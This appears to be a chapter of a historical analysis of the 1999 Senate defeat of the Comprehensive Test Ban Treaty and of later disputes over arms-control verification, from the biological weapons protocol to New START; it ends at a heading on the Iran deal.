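In 1992, soon after the Cold War ended, Congress imposed a moratorium on American nuclear tests and required the government to negotiate the comprehensive ban that Reagan had rejected. Talks from 1994 to 1996 produced the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and in September 1996 President Clinton became the first leader to sign it. The Senate voted it down on 13 October 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* notes that the Senate had not rejected a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

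### What the treaty required

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and has no end date, but it does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States reads it as a zero-yield ban, which rules out every explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Countries may still carry out subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. In October 1999 the defence secretary, William Cohen, told senators that 154 countries had signed it and 47 had ratified it (*Cohen Testimony on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999).

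The treaty also provided for the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations. Seismic stations record ground tremors, hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the sea, infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive debris. Cohen said 230 of the stations would add to what the United States already had. At a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, counted 31 stations in Russia, 11 in China and 17 in the Middle East.

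Sykes (2000) writes in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* that the seismic stations were designed to detect events of magnitude 4 anywhere in the world. That magnitude corresponds to a tamped explosion of about 200 to 500 tons in hard rock, where seismic waves travel well, and 800 tons to a few kilotons where they travel poorly. Sykes, a seismologist who had helped negotiate the 1974 threshold treaty, wanted the Senate to approve the test ban treaty.

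If the evidence looked suspicious, a member state could ask for an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council had to vote for it. The treaty gives 10 seats to Western Europe and North America and 7 to Eastern Europe, so even a request backed by all 17 would need 13 votes from other regions. American negotiators had wanted inspections to go ahead automatically, but China objected. The inspected country could also close an area of 50 square kilometres to inspectors. Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, complained that if the United States requested an inspection, no American could serve on the team.

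### Two years of delay and a private count

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton in a January 1998 letter that it was very low on the committee's list of priorities (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2001). Helms wanted Clinton to first submit two agreements that had nothing to do with verifying a test ban, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and amendments to the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

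The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) records a subcommittee hearing on 18 March 1998, so Clinton was not quite right when he later complained that opponents had refused to hold a single hearing. But Helms's own committee did not hold one until 7 October 1999, and Biden remarked that this final hearing was also its first.

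In the spring of 1999 Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, began asking colleagues how they would vote, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. His group compiled briefing books and arranged meetings with former defence secretaries and weapons scientists who opposed the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, by the treaty campaigner Daryl Kimball, cites Kyl's claim that 34 senators were ready to vote no by 14 September. By the end of the month he had 42 Republicans, eight more than he needed to block the treaty.

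The Democrats did not know about the count. All 45 had signed a letter in July demanding hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until the treaty reached the floor. At the end of September the majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them a vote within about a week. They bargained for a few days and accepted on 1 October. It would have been embarrassing to refuse a vote they had demanded for so long, and some hoped that wavering Republicans would not dare to vote down a popular treaty in public.

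The agreement allowed 14 hours of general debate and one amendment from each party's leader. By comparison, the 1987 missile treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the Senate floor. The limit on amendments probably mattered as much as the short time. In 1997 the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators attached almost two dozen conditions to satisfy sceptics. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that senators could not do the same for the test ban, because the agreement ruled out any further reservations, conditions or statements of understanding. A senator with a specific worry about verification therefore could not get it settled before voting.

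### Kyl's argument

Kyl opened the case against the treaty on 8 October, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999). He defined effective verification as high confidence that the United States would detect militarily significant cheating in a timely manner. This was close to the definition Nitze had given the Senate in 1988, and few supporters of the treaty would have disagreed with it. Kyl then said the United States could not confidently detect and identify tests of one kiloton or less and would not be able to in the near future.

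Kyl then counted as militarily significant any test that gave a country information it could use to maintain its weapons or develop better ones. American designers had generally been able to prove new designs with tests of 1 to 10 kilotons. For the sake of argument, Kyl assumed that other countries would also need more than one kiloton to develop a new design. The monitoring system was supposed to detect explosions of that size, but he pointed out that it could do so only if the country did not try to hide them.

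A country could hide a test by setting it off in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. Kyl said that this could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 70, the figure from the Sterling test of 1966. At that factor, a hidden one-kiloton test would look like an open test of about 14 tons, which he said was well below the threshold of detection. He added that a country could also explode a device on a barge in the open ocean, and nobody would be able to prove who had done it.

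Finally, Kyl turned to hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy, sometimes less than that of four pounds of conventional explosive. He said these tests helped scientists understand weapons physics, explore new designs, check existing weapons and keep up their skills, and that a country could carry them out with virtually no risk of detection. It might also claim that they were legal. John Holum, a State Department official, had admitted that the United States chose not to seek a definition of a nuclear explosion in the text, because agreeing on one would have been extremely difficult and possibly counterproductive. Nitze had made a similar and equally good argument in 1979 about imprecise terms in SALT II.

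The 14-ton figure is calculated correctly but is probably too low. Sterling's factor of 70 applied to low-frequency seismic waves. At the higher frequencies that nearby stations can record, Sykes puts the factor below 20, so the same test would look like an explosion of more than 50 tons. Kyl also called decoupling technologically simple, but a few sentences later he conceded that methods of evasion were expensive and complex.

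Other senators made much stronger claims. Lott said that a country could make a 70-kiloton test look like one kiloton, and Helms made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test. Sykes reports that nobody challenged either claim during the debate. Under Latter's rule, Lott's test would require a cavity of 4.9 million cubic metres at a depth of one kilometre in salt. That cavity would be about 210 metres across and have roughly 245 times the volume of the one used for Sterling. No country is known to have exploded a decoupled nuclear device in a salt cavity of any size that it dug for the purpose.

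### A standard no monitoring could meet

Kyl's definition of effective verification was reasonable, but his definition of military significance made it impossible to satisfy. Under that definition, any test that yields useful information is significant. Hydronuclear tests yield useful information, so the United States would have to detect explosions equal to a few pounds of TNT. Four pounds is about one 500,000th of a kiloton. Even if engineers could build a network that sensitive, a country could still learn something from a smaller experiment.

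Kyl's main example did not require such a strict standard. If he had kept to his assumption that testing a new design takes a yield of more than one kiloton, the United States would have needed to detect signals equivalent to about 14 tons. That is a demanding target, but engineers can work towards it, whereas his hydronuclear argument left them no such target.

Participants in the debate were using very different standards.

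| Who set the standard | What the United States had to be able to detect | Could some tests go undetected? |
|---|---|---|
| A presidential directive, as reported by Sykes | Hidden explosions of about a few kilotons | Yes, smaller ones |
| Cohen | Enough testing to undermine the American deterrent | Yes, occasional small ones |
| Kyl | Any test that helps a country maintain or improve its weapons | No |
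| Shelby | "Any and all" explosions banned by the treaty | No |

Shelby also worried, more narrowly, that small or hidden tests might let a country develop new weapons. But his wording shows that supporters did not invent the demand for complete detection. Bob Kerrey of Nebraska, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, told the same hearing that absolute verification was "an unattainable standard" that some people had made a condition of ratification, and that no treaty could meet it.

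The sceptics can reply that it was Clinton who chose a zero-yield ban. Earlier drafts had allowed some very small explosions. Nobody can fully verify a treaty that forbids tests nobody can detect, as James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, told the Senate. But that makes the treaty unsafe only if the undetectable tests could do real harm.

### The reply from the Pentagon

On 6 October the Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) heard Cohen; General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General John Shalikashvili, Shelton's predecessor. All three supported the treaty. Cohen told the senators that the United States would not detect every hidden test and that "from a national security perspective" it did not need to. He said it needed to detect testing of a size and number that could undermine the American nuclear deterrent. Shelton and Shalikashvili agreed that tests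 small enough to go undetected were not militarily significant.

Cohen thought that an occasional small secret test by Russia or China would be a serious political problem but would probably only confirm a repair to an existing warhead. Developing an advanced new warhead would require a larger series of tests, which would be easier to detect. For example, using figures that are not Cohen's, if each test had an independent one in five chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one in a series of six would be about 74 per cent.

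American testing records support him. Only about 5 per cent of US tests between 1980 and 1984 were below one kiloton, and most of those studied the effects of nuclear weapons rather than new designs. The physicist Richard Garwin testified that designers needed tests of around 10 kilotons to gain much confidence in a hydrogen bomb. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 1995 that a country would learn little about building a new type of weapon from the smallest hydronuclear tests.

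Kyl asked whether a test would be useful to the country that carried it out, while Cohen asked whether it would endanger the United States. A small test can easily be useful without endangering the United States, for instance if it reassures Russian engineers that an old warhead still works.

Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, gave the best answer to Cohen. He warned that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it gave up all nuclear explosions while others tested up to the limit of detection. Small advantages might accumulate over decades, and the treaty was permanent. Henry Kissinger, who announced his opposition to the treaty on the day of the vote, asked how supporters could be so sure that small tests would never matter when technology was changing so quickly. Nobody could be sure, but the United States had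 already carried out more than 1,000 tests, and without a treaty other countries could legally conduct underground tests of any size.

In *Senate Floor Speech*, Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, cited Cohen's admission that some tests would go undetected as a reason to vote against the treaty. Harold Brown had seen that any president who called verification "adequate" despite some undetected cheating risked giving opponents the same argument.

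### The CIA's assessment

The *Washington Post* reported on 3 October that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. According to Sykes's account of the story, Russia had twice in September carried out what might have been a nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, and the CIA had too little data to be sure. Congressional staff had heard about the assessment before Lott scheduled the vote.

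Russia's atomic energy minister told his American counterpart that the events were subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows, as Nilsen (1999) reported for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. The United States was doing similar experiments in Nevada. Such experiments take place underground and use much of the same equipment as nuclear tests, so a satellite photograph cannot show whether a small chain reaction occurred.

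Seismology could at least set an upper limit on the size of any explosion. The *Washington Times* gave the dates as 8 and 23 September. Norwegian seismologists detected nothing from the site on 23 September, when their instruments could have picked up a tamped explosion of about one ton. Sykes calculated that even an explosion fully decoupled in hard rock was unlikely to have exceeded about 15 tons. The 14-ton signal in Kyl's example would therefore have been clearly visible that day if it had come from the Russian site that most worried senators, although monitoring was less sensitive in many other places.

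The CIA and Sykes could both be right. The agency could not tell whether the yield was zero or a few tons, and a zero-yield ban prohibits even a few tons. Sykes thought that Russia could use legal experiments to learn anything it could learn from such a tiny explosion. In March 2001 the Congressional Research Service noted a report that American intelligence agencies were still bitterly divided over whether Russia had been carrying out very small tests.

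The CIA had made a mistake about the same site two years earlier. On 18 August 1997, shortly before Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, it issued an alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test on 16 August. Seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain soon identified the event as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea. In November the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear, but still would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. If it had been a tamped nuclear test, its yield would have been about 50 tons, so seismographs had detected and located a very small event. The false alarm arose partly because officials relied on only two stations and did not wait for more data.

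Intelligence officials had decided that their 1997 estimate of how well they could monitor the ban needed updating. They expected to finish the new one around the turn of the year. John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, was concerned that it would not be ready in time for the vote. A late estimate would have been a good reason to postpone the vote, but not to reject the treaty.

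### An arsenal without tests

Much of the opposition was about the American arsenal and had little to do with detecting secret Russian tests. Six former defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney, Frank Carlucci, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird, wrote to the Senate's leaders that the treaty would have one "dominant, inescapable result": confidence in American nuclear weapons would decline over the decades, and so would their power to deter an attack.

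They explained that each weapon has thousands of parts, some of them radioactive, which corrode and decay in ways nobody can fully predict. Replacement parts would differ from the originals because manufacturers had closed and environmental rules now banned some of the chemicals. Scientists with experience of testing would retire. About a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that appeared after deployment. The government planned to replace testing with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, but this programme, called stockpile stewardship, would not be complete for at least ten years. The six also doubted that a test ban would stop countries like North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons, and they raised verification last.

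The main objection of the treaty's opponents was that it would stop the United States from testing its own weapons. Even sensors that could detect every nuclear explosion on Earth would not have met that objection. Weinberger told the Foreign Relations Committee that the only way to know that a weapon worked was to test it, which is an argument against any comprehensive ban.

Supporters disputed the claim that the weapons needed testing. Kimball cited a 1996 study in which the three weapons laboratories counted about 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of them, and only one of the 387 tests since 1970 had uncovered a fault caused by ageing. Engineers found the rest mainly by taking weapons apart and inspecting them. These figures suggest that testing was a poor way to find the effects of age, which worried the six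 secretaries most. They do not directly contradict the secretaries' claim about a third of designs, because the laboratories counted individual defects and the secretaries counted types of weapon that needed a test.

The laboratory directors did not help the treaty's supporters when they told the Armed Services Committee on 7 October that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the stewardship programme would succeed. The next day they said in a joint statement that they were confident it would succeed if Congress funded it properly. The administration also promised that if officials could no longer vouch for an important weapon, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test the weapon.

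Some opponents also objected to the treaty's purpose. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, read out the passages of its preamble that describe a test ban as a step towards nuclear disarmament, and she called the treaty a long step towards disarming the United States alone. Spring made a similar charge that week in a Heritage Foundation paper that called the treaty dangerous. Kyl, whose objections also went beyond verification, told the Senate that arms control had been failing since the Catholic Church tried to ban the crossbow in 1139.

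### How the vote went

By 5 October the treaty's supporters knew that they would lose and began trying to postpone the vote. Helms would agree only if Clinton asked in writing for the treaty's withdrawal and promised that the Senate would not consider it again while he was president. On 11 October Clinton asked for a delay but refused to rule out another attempt. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported the treaty, explained in the Congressional Record (1999) that Lott did not want to face demands for a vote throughout the 2000 election year.

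On 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a postponement. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, offered not to bring the treaty back before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed. But any change to the schedule needed the consent of all 100 senators, and Kyl, Helms, Paul Coverdell, James Inhofe and Bob Smith told Lott they would block the postponement. Smith had said on the floor that there was "no conservative victory" in a delay that would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty.

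Democrats could also have stopped the vote with a simple majority on a procedural motion, but they lost 55 to 45. Every Republican voted with Lott, including all 24 who had signed the letter. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes, including four from Republicans, which was 19 short of the 67 it needed. Fifty-one senators voted against it and one voted "present".

Smith's remark and the procedural vote show that party advantage affected the timing, but not that opponents were insincere about the treaty. The Democrats had also hoped to use the issue in the 2000 election, and had demanded the vote without finding out whether they could win it.

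### Whether better monitoring would have changed the result

Kyl had 42 commitments to vote against the treaty before the *Washington Post* published its story and before any of the October hearings. If those senators all kept their commitments, the treaty could receive at most 58 votes, nine short of the required 67, even if better evidence about Novaya Zemlya persuaded every uncommitted senator. Supporters would have needed to win back some of the 42, many of whom had been hearing from Schlesinger and other critics about the ageing stockpile.

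For some senators, however, verification was the main issue. Shelby said it was his primary reason for voting no, and Warner listed it first among his three concerns. Better verification was unlikely to satisfy Shelby, who demanded the detection of any and all explosions. Warner may have been easier to satisfy. He helped to organise the letter asking for a delay, and after the vote he proposed a bipartisan commission to work out a better treaty. He had also told Specter that the record could justify a vote either way, depending on how one read the evidence.

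Changing the treaty's terms might have gained more votes than improving the sensors. After the defeat, some commentators suggested renegotiating the treaty to last for a fixed period and allow very small explosions. These changes would have reduced the problem of undetectable tests and the worry about giving up American tests forever. But other countries had already fought hard against such terms, and a treaty that allowed small tests would have done less to stop weapons development. The administration had accepted a permanent zero-yield ban to satisfy foreign governments, which made the treaty harder to defend in the Senate.

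Verification was an important argument in 1999, but better monitoring alone would almost certainly not have saved the treaty. A longer debate with room for conditions might have won over several Republicans, but was much less likely to have won over the 19 more senators the treaty needed.

### Kyl's denial and Lugar's objections

A week after the vote, Kyl denied in *The Real Story* that he and his allies had hidden motives. He mocked people who suspected senators of wanting to embarrass Clinton or withdraw from the world. He wrote that the Senate had rejected a bad treaty and that nobody had asked senators to oppose it out of party loyalty. He first explained the danger to the American arsenal, then argued that the treaty would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and only then called it unverifiable and unenforceable.

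Kyl put verification last, which supports part of his denial, because someone using it to disguise other objections would be unlikely to do so. He said openly that he would have opposed the treaty for other reasons. But he held its verification to a standard that no test ban could meet, and his speech did not say what monitoring would have been enough.

Kyl cited Richard Lugar of Indiana as evidence that opposition was not just partisan or isolationist. Lugar's opposition is the hardest to reconcile with the view that opponents used verification as a pretext, because he had fought for Senate approval of the 1987 missile treaty, the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, two treaties reducing long-range nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lugar (1999), in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, wrote that the test ban was not "of the same caliber".

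He gave specific reasons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection went ahead unless member states voted to stop it, while under the test ban it could not begin until 30 of them voted for it. The convention also did not let a country put large areas off limits. The United States and Russia disagreed about whether the test ban allowed hydronuclear tests. If inspectors found a violation, the likely penalty was sanctions, which governments had struggled to maintain even against Iraq, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto stronger action.

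Most of these were real defects, and negotiators could have fixed several of them without new technology. The chemical weapons treaty shows that governments would sometimes accept stronger inspection rules. Lugar was also consistent, since he had supported treaties whose inspections he thought were good enough. A country that suspected a hidden stock of nerve gas had a better chance of getting inspectors to the site than one that suspected a small nuclear test, though the stock is arguably at least as hard to find as the explosion, which seismographs may pick up from far away.

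Lugar's technical claims were weaker. He wrote that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons, although the planned network could detect much smaller ones in many regions if nobody tried to hide them. He also repeated a report that Russia was muffling tests in a large granite cave at Novaya Zemlya. Sykes replied that there was no granite at the test site itself, and that caves were usually too shallow to contain an explosion or full of water, which would prevent them from muffling it. Lugar had only a few days to examine the treaty and complained that the process was rushed, so he probably relied on material that opponents were circulating.

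Even Lugar put the stockpile before verification. He wrote that the country must have "complete faith" in any substitute for testing, a standard as hard to meet as complete detection. He also suggested that the most important debate might be whether the United States should resume limited testing. Stronger inspection rules would have met several of his objections, but a senator who thought the country might need to test again could not easily have voted for a permanent ban.

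## Uneven standards in later agreements, 2001 to 2020

In 1999 Jon Kyl held the test ban to a standard that no monitoring could meet. Less than four years later he praised a nuclear treaty with Russia that had no monitoring provisions of its own. One senator's change of tone proves little, but between 2001 and 2018 the United States took a position on five agreements whose verification was in dispute. Many of the same people argued about more than one of them, so their arguments can be compared to see whether they used the same standard each time.

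### Inspecting for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had secretly violated, had no inspections. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol to add them. Under the 2001 draft, each state would declare certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and a state could request an investigation of a suspicious site elsewhere.

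On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol even with changes. His speech, printed in the Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), claimed that the inspections would not catch cheats, and also that they would expose the secrets of American companies and of American research on defences against biological attack.

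Mahley supported the first claim by comparing biology with chemistry. The main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can visit each one regularly, and any undeclared plant is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do some weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. States would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If a country declared one site in ten and inspectors visited a tenth of the declared sites each year, the average site would have a 1 per cent chance of a visit each year. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley thought the least likely to cheat.

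Kenneth Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation, gave further reasons in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). He argued that equipment in a single room could grow enough bacteria for a devastating attack, and that a state no longer needed a stockpile because it could take over a legitimate factory and produce the weapon within days.

Supporters of the protocol wanted inspections to make cheating harder and riskier, even if they never found a weapon. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA Deputy Director of Intelligence, made this case at a briefing published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). He said nobody expected inspectors to walk in and detect a cheat, but a government that feared a visit would have to move its weapons work out of legal laboratories and into a completely separate secret operation. If the work stayed in those laboratories,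 more employees would know what the managers were hiding from inspectors, and one of them might talk. Ward reports that Clinton's officials also doubted that anyone could verify the convention, but they thought more openness would help to deter violations.

The evidence for the second claim became public six weeks after Mahley's speech. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts. Both used harmless substitutes. The Pentagon also planned to engineer a more potent strain of anthrax to see whether the American vaccine would work against it. Officials told the reporters that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The Arms Control Association's *International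 Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman's denial, "Absolutely not", but also reports her saying that the protocol would make biodefence very hard.

Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the draft protected companies and military research better than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate had approved in 1997. James Leonard, who had led the negotiation of the 1972 ban, suspected that the drug industry had more to do with the rejection than the military did.

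The claim that the protocol would have no benefits is hard to reconcile with the fear that inspectors might uncover lawful American secrets. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) quotes a senior official who said the protocol had "zero benefits". But if inspectors might uncover a lawful American secret, they might also uncover an unlawful foreign one, and The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) took the American anxiety as evidence that they might. Mahley could answer that honest countries would declare their laboratories while a cheat would work somewhere undeclared. That is a good reason to expect the protocol to have small benefits, but not to expect it to have none.

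The first claim is hard to call a pretext, since Mahley stated the second just as openly. The protocol might also have failed without him. Ward notes that the talks required consensus and that Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan were demanding changes that would have weakened the protocol. However, Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official who said that only the United States refused its support at the final session.

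### The Moscow Treaty

Presidents Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. Each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2005) notes that the treaty had none of the detailed definitions, counting rules or verification provisions that had become common since the late 1980s. The treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads. It depended for inspections on START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, which was due to expire three years before the new limit took effect.

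In the Senate debate of March 2003, Kyl called the treaty "a masterstroke" (Congressional Record 2003). He welcomed the end of the "arcane definitions and monitoring provisions" of earlier agreements, which he thought belonged to a time of hostility. He made a better argument when he pointed out that the United States had decided how many warheads it needed before it negotiated. If Russia cheated, the United States would have given up nothing it wanted to keep, and it could leave with three months' notice. The test ban, by contrast, was permanent and would have stopped tests that Kyl thought the country might need.

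This does not explain the vote on an amendment by John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who thought the treaty flimsy. The amendment would only have required American intelligence agencies to report each year on how well they could monitor Russian compliance and what would help them do it better. It would not have altered the treaty or needed Russian consent. It lost 50 to 45, and all 48 Republicans present voted against it. They included Kyl and Richard Shelby, who in 1999 had wanted to be able to detect "any and all" forbidden explosions.

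Two Democrats, Joseph Biden and Christopher Dodd, also voted no. Biden said it made little sense to ask for reports on monitoring that the treaty did not provide for. According to Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*, he also voted no because he had promised to oppose amendments in return for White House support for conditions his committee had already added. Richard Lugar argued that Americans working in Russia could already see what was happening, since the United States was paying to dismantle old Soviet weapons. He had visited a plant that destroyed four missiles a month. Kerry replied that his amendment concerned what the treaty limited, warheads on deployed missiles.

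The Senate then approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, remarked that either verification mattered less to his Republican colleagues than before or they had become more willing to trust. A few Republicans were uneasy. Conrad Burns of Montana said that Russia had not earned a blank cheque and that relying on START's inspections was unsatisfactory, but he too voted against Kerry's proposed reports. The Heritage Foundation later wanted the United States and Russia to add a verification protocol to the Moscow Treaty before they negotiated further cuts.

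### A ban on making fissile material

Since 1995 the United States had urged other countries to negotiate an "effectively verifiable" ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Its position changed in July 2004, when Jackie Sanders, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, said a review had raised serious concerns that "realistic, effective verification" was "not achievable", according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Shifts Fissile Material Ban Policy*. The United States still wanted the ban, and it later proposed a draft with no verification provisions.

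The official reasons resembled Mahley's. *The Fissban* (du Preez 2005) quotes the American position that effective inspections would be so extensive that they could compromise the security of important signatories, and so expensive that many countries would hesitate to accept them. In a 2007 speech quoted by E-International Relations, Christopher Ford, a senior American official, set the standard as detecting a violation in time to persuade the violator to reverse it, and said that no achievable combination of measures would meet it. The Arms Control Association reported that the new position helped to stall the talks, because other governments still wanted a treaty they could verify.

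The Obama administration went back to seeking effective verification. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, complained that the administration had not explained why the earlier conclusion was wrong. The complaint was reasonable, because a new administration does not change how hard it is to detect a hidden enrichment plant.

Bush's officials were more consistent than their critics acknowledged. On biological weapons, Russian warheads and fissile material, they supported a ban or limit without inspections whose burdens they thought would outweigh the information gained. But if an unverifiable ban on fissile material was worth having, an imperfectly verifiable ban on nuclear tests might have been too. The test ban differed in what the United States had to give up. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, had chosen its own number of warheads and had already stopped making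 fissile material for weapons, but many of the test ban's opponents wanted to keep the right to test. They demanded stricter verification when a treaty would have prevented the United States from doing something they valued.

### New START

START expired on 5 December 2009, ending the inspections the Moscow Treaty relied on. A month earlier, Kyl had warned the Senate that nobody seemed to know what would replace them, which he said "borders on malpractice", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Jon Kyl vs. Jon Kyl on New START* (2009) noted that he had apparently not objected when the Bush administration decided against extending START in 2007 and 2008.

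Paula DeSutter's reversal was clearer. DeSutter, who was in charge of verification at the State Department under Bush, told Reuters in 2007 that many of START's provisions were "no longer necessary", including its detailed lists of weapons and its verification measures. In August 2010 she criticised Obama for letting START lapse. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Verification, GOP style* (2010) set the two statements side by side. The centre campaigned for the new treaty, but the quotations are evidence of her reversal regardless of its position.

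Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had signed that treaty, New START, in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. DeSutter called it much less verifiable than START and complained that it allowed 18 inspections a year instead of 28. Daryl Kimball set out the administration's reply in The Moscow Times. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had testified that the number of inspections was about the same for all practical purposes. Kimball explained that inspectors could now check missiles and warheads on the same visit, so ten of the new inspections each counted as two old ones, which with the other eight made 28. Inspectors also had only 35 sites to cover, because the old total of 70 included sites in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

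The critics had stronger arguments about what the inspectors would be checking. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith 2020) recounts the case made by Senator Kit Bond, a Missouri Republican for whom Smith had drafted a classified report. Like SALT II, START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the United States could count most missiles by satellite and multiply by that number. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile, which satellites cannot see. Inspectors could check about ten missiles a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force.

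Smith overstates the problem in arguing that nobody can draw conclusions about the whole force from such a small sample. Suppose Russia had 400 missiles and secretly put three extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors chose missiles at random, and crews could not remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrived, ten inspections a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 in the first year and a 96 per cent chance within three years. Russia would have gained 120 warheads, about 8 per cent of the total limit of 1,550. But Smith is right that one overloaded missile would not prove that Russia had exceeded that limit.

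New START also dropped START's ban on encrypting telemetry and its requirement to hand over complete recordings. Instead, the two sides would exchange data on no more than five tests a year. Analysts had less need for telemetry to check compliance because New START did not limit how much weight a missile could carry. Smith thinks it should have. He also regrets the loss of the permanent American post at the Votkinsk missile plant, where inspectors counted new mobile missiles. The count was inexpensive. In 1991 the Pentagon put the cost of running that post and its Russian counterpart in Utah at $12.4 million a year.

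Bond worried most that Russia could legally test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, and store the rest for a crisis. Better inspections would not have helped, since there would have been no violation to find. Smith cites an estimate that the United States could add even more warheads this way than Russia could. The Moscow Treaty had allowed the same thing, and Bond had voted for that treaty and against Kerry's annual reports.

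Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center charged that some of New START's critics regarded the Moscow Treaty as a model, and said that rejecting New START would not improve verification. By December 2010, the Moscow Treaty was still in force but its borrowed inspections had ended, so rejecting New START for having too few inspections would leave none until negotiators produced something better. Bond's supporters could hope to send the negotiators back for stricter terms, but Krepon expected that to take years.

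Smith concedes that Russia appears to have complied with New START, but adds that nobody can really know because "we've never found anything successfully hidden", the maxim Krass had encountered in the 1980s. Smith's doubts about Russia had some basis. He notes that during the Senate debate, Russia was preparing to violate the 1987 missile treaty with a new cruise missile, and he believes New START would have failed if senators had known.

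### Money for the weapons laboratories

Kyl's conditions for supporting New START concerned American weapons more than Russian ones. He wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain US nuclear warheads. In November 2010, the administration offered a significant increase (The Moscow Times, 2010), which brought planned spending to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl called the offer "a step in the right direction" but would not commit to supporting the treaty.

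The White House offered money for American laboratories because Kyl and others had asked for it. They shared the worry about an ageing arsenal that the six former defence secretaries had expressed in 1999. The money would not help inspectors count Russian warheads, and if verification had been the decisive objection, the White House would have had to offer more inspections or better intelligence. The spending is connected to verification in one way, because the "adequate" standard requires the United States to respond to cheating as well as detect it, and a country with working warhead factories can respond faster. But Kyl would have had the same reason to want the factories if monitoring had been perfect.

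The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed with 97 senators voting. In *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (2011) credited Kyl above all with winning the money for the weapons complex, but still thought the treaty badly flawed. Kyl voted against the treaty despite the bargain, though the bargain may have made it easier for other Republicans to vote yes.

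### The Iran deal and the 24 days

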